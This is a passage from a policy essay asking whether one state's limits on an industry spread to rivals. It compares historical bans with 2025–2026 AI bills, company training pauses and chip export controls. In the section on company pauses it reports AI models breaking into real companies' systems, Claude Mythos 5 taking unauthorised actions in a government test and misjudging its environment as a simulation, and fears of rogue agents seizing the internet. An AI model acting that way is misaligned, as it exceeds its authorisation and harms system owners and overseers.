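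Acorn and Allen also accounted for how much each country exported to places with serious corruption. Companies that sell in such places probably pay more bribes, which gives both American and local prosecutors more to find. The two kinds of prosecution could therefore occur together without one causing the other. Once these exports were included, the effect of American cases was no longer statistically significant. The best estimate was still a 1.6-fold increase in the odds of a first case, but the margin of error included both no effect and a fairly large one. On this evidence, prosecuting a rival's companies may prompt its government to bring a first case, but it has not been shown to produce lasting enforcement.

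### The pause of 2025 and after

In February 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new foreign bribery investigations for 180 days, except where the attorney general allowed one. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he argued that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". In 1977, senators had argued for the law on national security grounds.

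By then the treaty had formally bound rival countries for more than twenty years. But so few of them prosecuted that an American company could still complain that it faced stricter treatment than its competitors. This weak compliance made the treaty a less convincing answer to the argument that the law put American companies at a disadvantage.

The department issued new guidelines on 9 June 2025 and lifted the pause the next day. The stated aims were to reduce undue burdens on American companies abroad and to concentrate on conduct that undermines national interests (Anders, Savarese and Flodr, 2025, *DOJ Announces New Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement Guidelines*). Prosecutors must now consider factors including links to drug cartels, national security, the seriousness of the misconduct and whether American companies lost a fair chance to compete (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026, *Anti-corruption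 enforcement and compliance*). The last factor makes concern for American companies' competitiveness a reason to prosecute.

FCPA enforcement fell steeply in 2025 but did not stop. In *FCPA Year-in-Review*, Parker, Holtmeier and colleagues (2026) count seven Justice Department actions that year and none by the SEC, the lowest total since their law firm began keeping track in 2010. Brewster counted an average of about 21 a year for 1997–2016.

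In July 2026 the agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes guilty pleas that month by two former executives over bribes in Latin America, although most of the conduct was more than a decade old. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under that act, a newer law that applies to foreign officials who demand bribes.

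The pause gave other governments an excuse to relax if they had kept their bans only because of American pressure, but some increased their efforts. In March 2025, British, French and Swiss prosecutors agreed to cooperate on cases, as the Serious Fraud Office's *International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* (2025) records. The United States did not ignore the convention entirely either, since its representatives gave the OECD's bribery working group an oral update on the order that same month (OECD, 2025).

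Bonucci and Maia Daniel (2026) write in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* that for 25 years the convention's 46 parties could assume one of them would lead, but no longer can. It is too early to tell whether the others will keep prosecuting without that leader.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

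The ban cost Americans fairly little. Sprays had been one of the largest uses of CFCs, but companies could switch to pumps or other propellants, some of them cheaper. CFC makers lost part of their market but kept the rest, including refrigeration and air conditioning, where CFCs had no easy substitute.

For several years after this loss, the producers did not push for similar restrictions abroad. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, opposed further limits and cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986, it and the industry's main lobby group accepted international controls. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before, and an environmental group was suing to force the American government to regulate CFCs further. Producers could expect stricter rules at home whatever happened abroad, and an international limit would at least apply to their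 European competitors too.

DuPont also stood to sell the substitutes. They were more expensive than CFCs, so customers would buy them in quantity only if governments restricted CFCs. Historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with the science and the fear of domestic regulation. DuPont acted eight years after the aerosol ban, when new limits seemed likely, so the prospect of another unilateral limit seems to have affected it more than the cost of the first.

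In the negotiations, each side tried to pass its own rules on to others, which would have placed very little new burden on itself. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already given up CFC aerosols and proposed a worldwide ban on them. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which it had already adopted and which left its factories room to grow.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further than both. Its parties agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, with ten extra years for developing countries. The treaty also barred parties from importing CFCs from non-members and provided for later restrictions on products that contained them. Each new member therefore reduced the market left to any country that hoped to profit by staying out.

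The trade clauses were not enough to bring in two critical states, China and India, which joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Rich countries then brought forward their deadline and stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty.

Compliance was good but not perfect. After 2012, scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after they published their findings. Anyone can detect a banned gas by sampling the air, but a hidden laboratory or a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

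Ozone is the best evidence that a domestic limit can become a universal rule, but it is weaker evidence that American restraint caused the rule. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than controlling CFCs would cost, so they would have had good reason to want foreign production stopped even if American companies had never stopped using CFCs in spray cans.

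### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American biological research to defence. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The military gave up an arsenal and some staff lost their jobs, but no industry lost foreign customers.

The renunciation also did little to weaken the United States militarily, because it could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers worried that continued American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This safety motive applied to foreign programmes from the start. Nixon also supported the principles of a British draft treaty on the day of his announcement, so the campaign for a general limit began together with the American one.

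The Soviet Union at first wanted a treaty that also covered chemical weapons. It dropped this condition in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

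The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

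Ken Alibek, who had been deputy chief of the Soviet biological weapons programme before he emigrated to the United States, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had really ended the American programme. Neither country had the right to inspect the other's laboratories, so they had no sure way to check.

The United States kept its own ban even when it strongly suspected Soviet violations. These suspicions created less pressure for repeal than one would expect, because the country had given up something it barely needed. States with advanced AI industries would probably find it harder to keep a limit if they suspected a rival of cheating.

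Nearly every state has now joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments no longer openly defend these weapons. But in 2001 the United States, which had been the state most committed to restraint, rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

### Carbon

Since 2005, European power stations and large factories have needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Makers of steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser are the most exposed to foreign competition. For years the EU dealt with their complaints mainly by giving them free permits, which reduced their losses without requiring anything of other countries.

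The EU's first serious attempt to apply its carbon price to foreigners failed. In 2012 it extended the system to flights between Europe and the rest of the world. China, India and the United States objected, and Congress passed a law that let the government bar American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights within the year. Governments later agreed on a weaker worldwide scheme for aviation.

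The EU's border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, is a more careful attempt. Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023. Since January 2026 they have owed a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain goods, though they are not due to buy the first certificates until February 2027. European producers will lose their free permits as the charge rises, a process that should be complete in 2034. The policy's official purpose is to prevent leakage, so the competitive and environmental motives both support it.

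A country can reduce the charge by pricing carbon itself, because the EU deducts what the producer has already paid. The money then goes to its own treasury instead of Europe's. But the incentive is limited. If a country makes 100 tonnes of steel, emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and exports five tonnes of the steel to Europe, a domestic carbon price of €20 would cost its producers €4,000 and save them only €200 at the European border. The government would gain revenue, but its steelmakers would have good reason to oppose the policy. They could also reduce the charge by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

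The evidence that trading partners have responded is suggestive at best. Turkey, which sells a lot to Europe, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market. In the same year, China extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, three of the industries that the border charge covers. But China had been running regional carbon markets since 2013, and its national market started trading in July 2021, two days after the European Commission formally proposed the charge, so the proposal can't have caused the launch, though it may have influenced the expansion.

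India has been developing a carbon market while attacking the charge as an unfair trade barrier. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization. The United States still has no national carbon price. Countries that sell heavily to Europe also tend to have other reasons to align with it, so the effect of the charge is hard to isolate. Charging began so recently that nobody yet knows how many of the new carbon markets will impose a price high enough to change what factories do.

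### A pause that stayed at home

Like the norms behind the one-third estimate, these cases are well known partly because the states involved promoted their rules abroad, so they provide almost no evidence of how often limits spread. Three of the four bans led to a treaty. Three were also American, and few other states could have offered or withheld as much as the United States.

The American pause on gain-of-function research is one of the limits that did not spread. Such research alters a virus in ways that may make it more infectious or deadly, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily.

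Some researchers lost grants or had to halt experiments. The government spent the next three years reviewing the risks and did not campaign to make other countries stop. No other country followed with a comparable pause. In December 2017 the government lifted the funding pause and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals.

An escaped virus can cross borders, so the United States had a safety motive to press other states to do the same. But the pause was temporary from the beginning, so scientists who wanted to resume their work could expect it to end without a diplomatic campaign. They had little to gain from spending years trying to stop their colleagues abroad. A short pause on frontier AI might produce the same result, especially if companies expected it to end before any treaty could take effect.

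| Limit | What the state gave up | Who lost | What it did abroad | What others did | Did the limit last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on foreign bribery, 1977 | Contracts won through bribes | Exporters | Sought a treaty for two decades, then prosecuted foreign companies | Signed in 1997; many seldom or never prosecuted | The law did; enforcement was weak until 1997 and fell sharply in 2025 |
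| US ban on most CFC aerosols, 1978 | One large use of CFCs | CFC makers, modestly | Sought a worldwide aerosol ban, then broader cuts | Joined a treaty with trade restrictions and, later, funding | Yes, and it became a near-total phase-out |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | A weapon of limited military use | The weapons programme and its staff | Supported a treaty without inspections | Nearly all joined; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Yes |
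| EU carbon price, 2005 | Free emissions for power and heavy industry | Exposed manufacturers, cushioned by free permits | Tried to charge foreign flights, then imposed a border charge | Some created or expanded carbon markets; others objected | Yes, and it became stricter |
| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Some federally funded virus research | Researchers | No campaign for foreign pauses | No comparable pauses | No, it ended in 2017 |

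## AI limits at home and what they demand of other countries

Governments have imposed several mild limits on AI since 2024, and in 2026 legislators proposed some severe ones. Nearly all the demands on other countries are in the severe proposals, none of which had become law by December 2026.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it limits | What it asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
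| EU AI Act | In force, with duties arriving in stages | How developers test, document and secure models sold in the EU | Their developers must meet the same duties to sell in the EU |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | Safety plans and incident reports | Nothing |
| American export restriction on two Anthropic models | Over; it lasted several weeks in summer 2026 | Access to finished models | Nothing |
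| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | Introduced in March, not passed | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Comparable safeguards, or no American AI hardware |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Introduced in September, not passed | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI for a time | A worldwide ban, as an aim of American policy |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Introduced in September; the government opposes it | Superintelligence and the steps towards it | A worldwide ban, which ministers would have to seek |

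### The limits in force

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must also test that model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These requirements do not stop a company from training a stronger model.

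The act covers any model sold in the EU, wherever its developer is based. Like the carbon border charge, it applies to foreign companies as a condition of access to the EU market, so a Californian company selling to French customers has the same duties as a French one. Despite these equal duties, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay in July 2025. They did not ask the EU to make other countries adopt the same rules.

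In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, but left the duties on frontier developers largely alone. Concern about competitiveness therefore led the Commission to propose relaxing a limit at home, as it usually does in AI politics. The EU has also asked for more abroad. The Commission's president joined the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, but that call is based on fear of the technology rather than on European losses.

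California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The governor signed it that December only after agreeing on changes that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The two states' rules converged without any foreign policy, but on the weaker version.

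The sponsors of these laws and of a third in Illinois did press others to do more. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier laboratory to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The sponsors published it on 3 September, after reports of AI agents breaking into real companies' systems. They addressed it to the laboratories because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but said it was no substitute for state, federal or international measures.

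They would have struggled to do anything similar abroad, because American states cannot make treaties and the federal government controls foreign trade. A state legislator who feared a Chinese laboratory could appeal to it, but had no chips or market access to withhold. The statement is some evidence that people who restrain an industry may go on to ask for more. It is weaker evidence that they acquire a grievance against foreigners, because it contains no complaint that the three states had lost business.

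Many smaller places have limited AI too. More than 100 American communities had enacted moratoriums on data centres by March 2026, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Local residents mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. A town that keeps out a data centre gets most of what it wanted even if the next county builds one, so it has little reason to press other places to do the same.

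### The export restriction of summer 2026

The Trump administration came closer than any of these legislators to stopping a frontier AI product. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had to delay that model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Anthropic later regained permission to offer its models. Nolan describes the policy as having few rules and little transparency.

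This episode shows that Washington can be willing to hold back its own AI companies, since it accepted for several weeks that they would lose customers. But the restriction covered only the use of finished models, so the companies could still train stronger ones. It was also an export control, which is meant to keep foreigners from getting something rather than to get them to give anything up.

Even so, the restriction could have led to some pressure on other countries. A government that withholds a dangerous model has some reason to ask other producers to withhold theirs, because foreign customers lose nothing if they can buy an equivalent elsewhere. The administration did not campaign for common limits, and in September Trump told the United Nations that he rejected international control of AI. The companies also had little reason to campaign for common limits. Once they could sell their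 models again, they had no continuing loss that foreign limits could make up for, much like the virologists whose funding pause was always going to end.

### Withholding American hardware

The bills would require much more. Senator Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to make the federal government approve AI products before their release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment.

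Section 4 would require the commerce secretary to prohibit "the export, reexport, or in-country transfer of computing infrastructure hardware" for use in AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale. The prohibition would apply to every country without laws "comparable to the laws described in section 3(b)(1)".

The cross-reference is to section 3(b)(1), which contains the safeguards, not the moratorium. A country with similar safeguards could therefore keep building data centres and still buy American chips, while one that stopped all construction but passed no such laws could not buy them. The bill would press other countries to adopt the rules the United States hoped to have later, rather than the moratorium it had just imposed on itself.

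Those rules go far beyond AI safety. Read literally, the bill would require a comparable foreign law to deny subsidies to new data centres, ensure that they created union jobs and let local communities reject them. The bill does not define "comparable", so the commerce secretary could interpret it strictly enough to exclude almost every country, or loosely enough to accept a government that had passed a vague law on product testing.

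The timing would also be awkward, because the export ban would start the day the bill became law, before the United States had the safeguards itself. The purpose of the moratorium is to wait for them. Exports for AI would stop at once to almost every country, including Britain and Japan as well as China. The ban would outlast the moratorium because section 4 has no end date.

This measure fits the claim about restraint better than the others here. The export clause would keep chips that American companies could no longer use from reaching foreign developers. It also offers other governments a way to regain access, though they might not accept it.

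The sponsors gave a different reason for the clause. Sanders's office said in the announcement that the bill would stop a global race to be the first country to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs, or to build an AI "that destroys the planet". These concerns about safety and workers would apply just as well to a country with no moratorium. The bill also lacks natural commercial allies. American chip designers would lose customers at home and abroad. AI developers might welcome a ban on supplying their foreign competitors if the moratorium were already law, but until then they would do better to fight the moratorium.

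Sanders quotes two company heads in the bill's findings to support it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed. Both men wanted their rivals to be bound first or at the same time, but the bill would stop American construction immediately.

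Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez prepared a House version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press judged the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### A worldwide ban as American policy

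Sanders's second bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would ban superintelligence itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, defines superintelligence as an AI system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

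The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules for it. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold the EU uses. The EU requires developers who reach that threshold to do more testing, while the bill would require them to stop and later obtain a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

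U.S. policy would be to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". This goal is more ambitious than the moratorium bill's, but the means are weaker. The moratorium bill would order the commerce secretary to block exports to any country that failed a test, whereas a statement of policy usually lets the president decide how hard to press. A president who did not believe in the danger could comply by doing very little.

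The sponsors again argue for the ban on safety grounds. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar warned that superintelligence could put Americans' security, freedom and lives at risk. Sanders wanted to stop systems that humanity could not control "at home and around the world". Neither argument depends on what the ban would cost American companies.

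Opponents did point to that loss. Within the day, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and scientific progress, higher productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Like the West Indian planters before 1807, these critics are trying to prevent the limit, not to extend it to rivals.

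Some AI industry employees took the other side. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports endorsements from current staff at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Commercial interest is an unlikely explanation for their support, since the bill would hurt the companies that employ them. The article also describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

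### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in Britain's Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer. Under clause 32, the home secretary "must seek to secure an international agreement" whose main purpose is a worldwide prohibition. Ministers would also have to convene or co-convene an international meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations.

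Under the same clause, the treaty should include "measures to induce the accession of non-parties", which could mean trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol or payments like those that brought China and India into it. But the future parties would have to agree on these measures. The draft gives ministers no chips to withhold and no power to tax foreign products, so at first Britain would have to rely on persuasion.

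The draft is severe at home. It defines superintelligence by a system's ability to overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Waiting until a system could do that would be unsafe, so the draft also criminalises some earlier steps. Developers could not let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research on their own, and would risk prosecution if they deliberately improved an AI's ability to break into computers. These rules resemble the equipment clause in the slave-trade treaties, which let a court condemn a ship for being fitted out to carry slaves. The most serious offences carry up to life imprisonment, and a company could have to pay 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

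The draft would also let laboratories avoid the restrictions by moving their work abroad, because nobody would commit an offence "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". A London laboratory that ran its training in a foreign data centre might still be liable if a substantial part of the organisation or technical work took place in Britain, but it would escape liability if it also moved its researchers to California. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent company, could do this more easily than most.

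The bill would have a foreign aim from the beginning, unlike the slave trade act of 1807. Clause 1 names progress towards an international agreement as one of the bill's three purposes, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". That makes sense for a country with little of the world's AI computing power. A ban covering only Britain would do little to protect it from American or Chinese systems, so its main value would be making Britain a more credible advocate for an international agreement.

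Sobel also treats the danger as common to all countries. He wrote for PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as the rest of the world, and that no country could wield it as a weapon. In the Commons he called such a system "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. If rivals believed this, they would need little pressure to adopt similar limits.

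More than 70 MPs and peers supported him in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". However, signing a letter is much less politically risky than voting against one's party.

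The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

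British ministers want an international role, so a state can evidently want influence over other countries' AI without first restricting its own. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that presents itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Earlier in the year, a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate carefully, "without stifling innovation", and keep the country globally competitive (Westminster Brief, 2026).

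### Foreign clauses written before any loss

The sponsors of all three bills planned the campaign abroad at the same time as the limit at home. In the claim about restraint, the domestic limit and its cost come first and create the motive to campaign abroad. The bills cannot show that this happens, because they have not yet restrained anyone and their sponsors already wanted a worldwide limit.

Competition may still have influenced the drafting. Anyone who proposes to stop American AI will be told that China would take the lead, and a clause about foreign development is the obvious answer. The sponsors may have included it to win votes by reducing the expected competitive loss. This is a plausible guess, but the sponsors publicly give safety as their reason, and either motive would produce the same clause.

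Putting the demand into the statute could also bring pressure on other countries sooner. After 1807 Britain took almost thirty years to escalate its campaign, partly because abolitionists had other priorities. A law like the moratorium bill would put pressure on other countries from its first day, whether or not any group was lobbying for it. The American conservation laws that DeSombre studied threatened import restrictions in much the same way. But the legislature could later remove the clause, and the AI companies, chip designers and foreign governments hurt by it would all ask for its removal.

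### What the companies did between July and September

Companies are a smaller test case, because some of them have held themselves back. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

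The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted one to be possible later. Experts told her that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This is the same competitive loss as in the earlier model, but for a single company.

Two companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training of unreleased models for a few weeks. Two incidents that became public in late July had prompted Anthropic's pause. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue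 agent hacks* that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress across the industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. The only measure Anthropic would take alone was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The others required companies or governments to act together.

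ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the levels of agreement that Amodei proposed between the United States and its adversaries, in order of difficulty.

1. Ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as helping people to make biological weapons.
2. Test models before release for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Set a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.

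He compared the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. In his view, slowing from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Gan similarly found that a drastic slowdown can preserve a lead that a complete stop would lose, depending on how close the follower is.

Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, even though his chief scientist had signed the July statement. So a competitor followed Anthropic's example on evaluator access, the easier step, within days, while companies still said they should take the harder step of slowing development together.

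### Two readings of the companies' motives

On the safety reading, the companies were responding to behavior that frightened them. Their models had broken into real systems, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had continued to treat its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was real. Both companies gave up training time. OpenAI slowed work on its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns and postponed its share sale until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

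Some of what the companies asked for could also hurt them. Anthropic makes some of the most advanced models, and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block such models if they proved unsafe. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had promised to support international rules on when development should slow or stop. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, accepting this "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

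A company may also have an innocent reason for needing others to act. If it sincerely fears the technology, it will want common limits when its own caution would only give the lead to a less careful developer. It also has a legal reason to involve the government, because rivals that agree among themselves to restrict their output may be breaking competition law. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, but Anthropic had asked for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable.

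The commercial reading is that the leading AI companies would gain from a slowdown. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open source and concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a republished article from The Conversation, lists several other possible benefits. A voluntary slowdown could prevent stricter limits, such as the Sanders ban. Expensive safety standards and chip controls could keep smaller companies and Chinese ones from catching up. The leading companies could also concentrate on earning back what they had spent, and they would have a respectable explanation if their models' progress slowed.

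Suppose a rule requiring evaluators, monitoring and safety reports cost every frontier developer $100 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 20 per cent. The larger company might support the rule even if it thought the danger was exaggerated, for the reasons Salop and Scheffman gave in 1983.

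The suspicion that a slowdown would hide a plateau fits poorly with the companies' own warnings, because they were telling investors and governments that their models were improving too fast. A wish to avoid harsher laws is more plausible, since the essay appeared nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, but Anthropic's pause had begun weeks before the announcement. The charge about shutting out competitors is the hardest to dismiss. If it were true, leading companies would be expected to favour costly standards and limits on Chinese developers, and Anthropic did favour both.

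### Why the order of events cannot settle it

A dangerous incident gives a company two reasons to act. It is evidence that the technology is unsafe, and it exposes the company to lawsuits, new laws and a lower share price. An executive worried about safety, the business or both would pause training, admit the problem, invite outside inspectors and call for rules that bind everybody.

Even the causes of the pauses are unclear. The Hugging Face breach, the July statement and the start of Anthropic's pause all came within a few weeks of each other. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the statement, while the companies pointed to the incidents. Sanders's office, however, wrote on 3 September that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep its earlier promises to stop if its technology became unsafe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first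 step but objected that they were ad hoc.

The sequence also does not show that restraint produced the demand for limits on others, because the demand came first. Amodei argued for tighter chip controls on China in January 2025, about a year and a half before Anthropic paused any training in response to these incidents, and he said in February 2026 that he favoured slowing down if other countries did. The pauses were too short to have caused a lasting competitive loss.

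Companies' later conduct would be better evidence of their motives. A company driven mainly by safety should keep its limits for some time after rivals refuse to match them, and should support rules that burden it more than smaller competitors, whereas one driven mainly by profit should support rules only until they threaten its next model. Neither test is perfect, because a sincere company might resume work if it believed that its absence made the race more dangerous, and a calculating one might accept a burdensome rule to avoid a worse one.

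The claim about restraint could still hold if the cynics are right that AI companies lobby for worldwide rules out of self-interest. It requires someone at home with a selfish reason to want rivals restricted, and a profitable company lobbying for such rules would fit that description well. West Indian planters had such a reason but too few votes, while AI companies have far more money and better access to ministers.

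Much depends, however, on what they ask governments to do to those rivals. According to The Conversation, Amodei's plan would restrict chip exports to companies and countries that did not agree to prioritise safety, so a Chinese developer could gain something by accepting a limit. On the day of the essay, Heck called for blocking the most advanced chips from "adversarial nations like China", without any such condition. If the Chinese government expected to lose the chips whatever it did, it would have no reason to slow its developers in return.

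## Whether rivals would follow a state that limits AI

The United States has withheld its best AI chips from China since 2022 without limiting its own developers. If it did limit its developers, chip controls would probably be its strongest means of pressing China to do the same. The record of those controls so far gives some idea of what such pressure could achieve.

### How chip controls work

Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia and a few other, mostly American, firms design the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML, the only company that makes the kind that prints the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside each chip.

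American rules can reach foreign companies in the chip supply chain because their factories use American equipment and software. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a foreign-made chip if American technology helped to produce it. In October 2022 it used this power to stop sales to China of chips above a certain performance, and also restricted the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover those too.

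The United States has since tightened and then loosened its chip controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, but it reversed this in July. That December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

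None of these export-control decisions depended on whether China limited its own AI developers. Chinese officials have seen the rules loosened for American revenue and tightened for American security, so they have little reason to think that a safety law would get them more chips. A United States that had limited its own AI would have to convince them that access to chips now depended on China doing the same. Because most of the controls are already in place, it could mainly offer to ease them, not threaten to impose them.

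### What the controls have achieved

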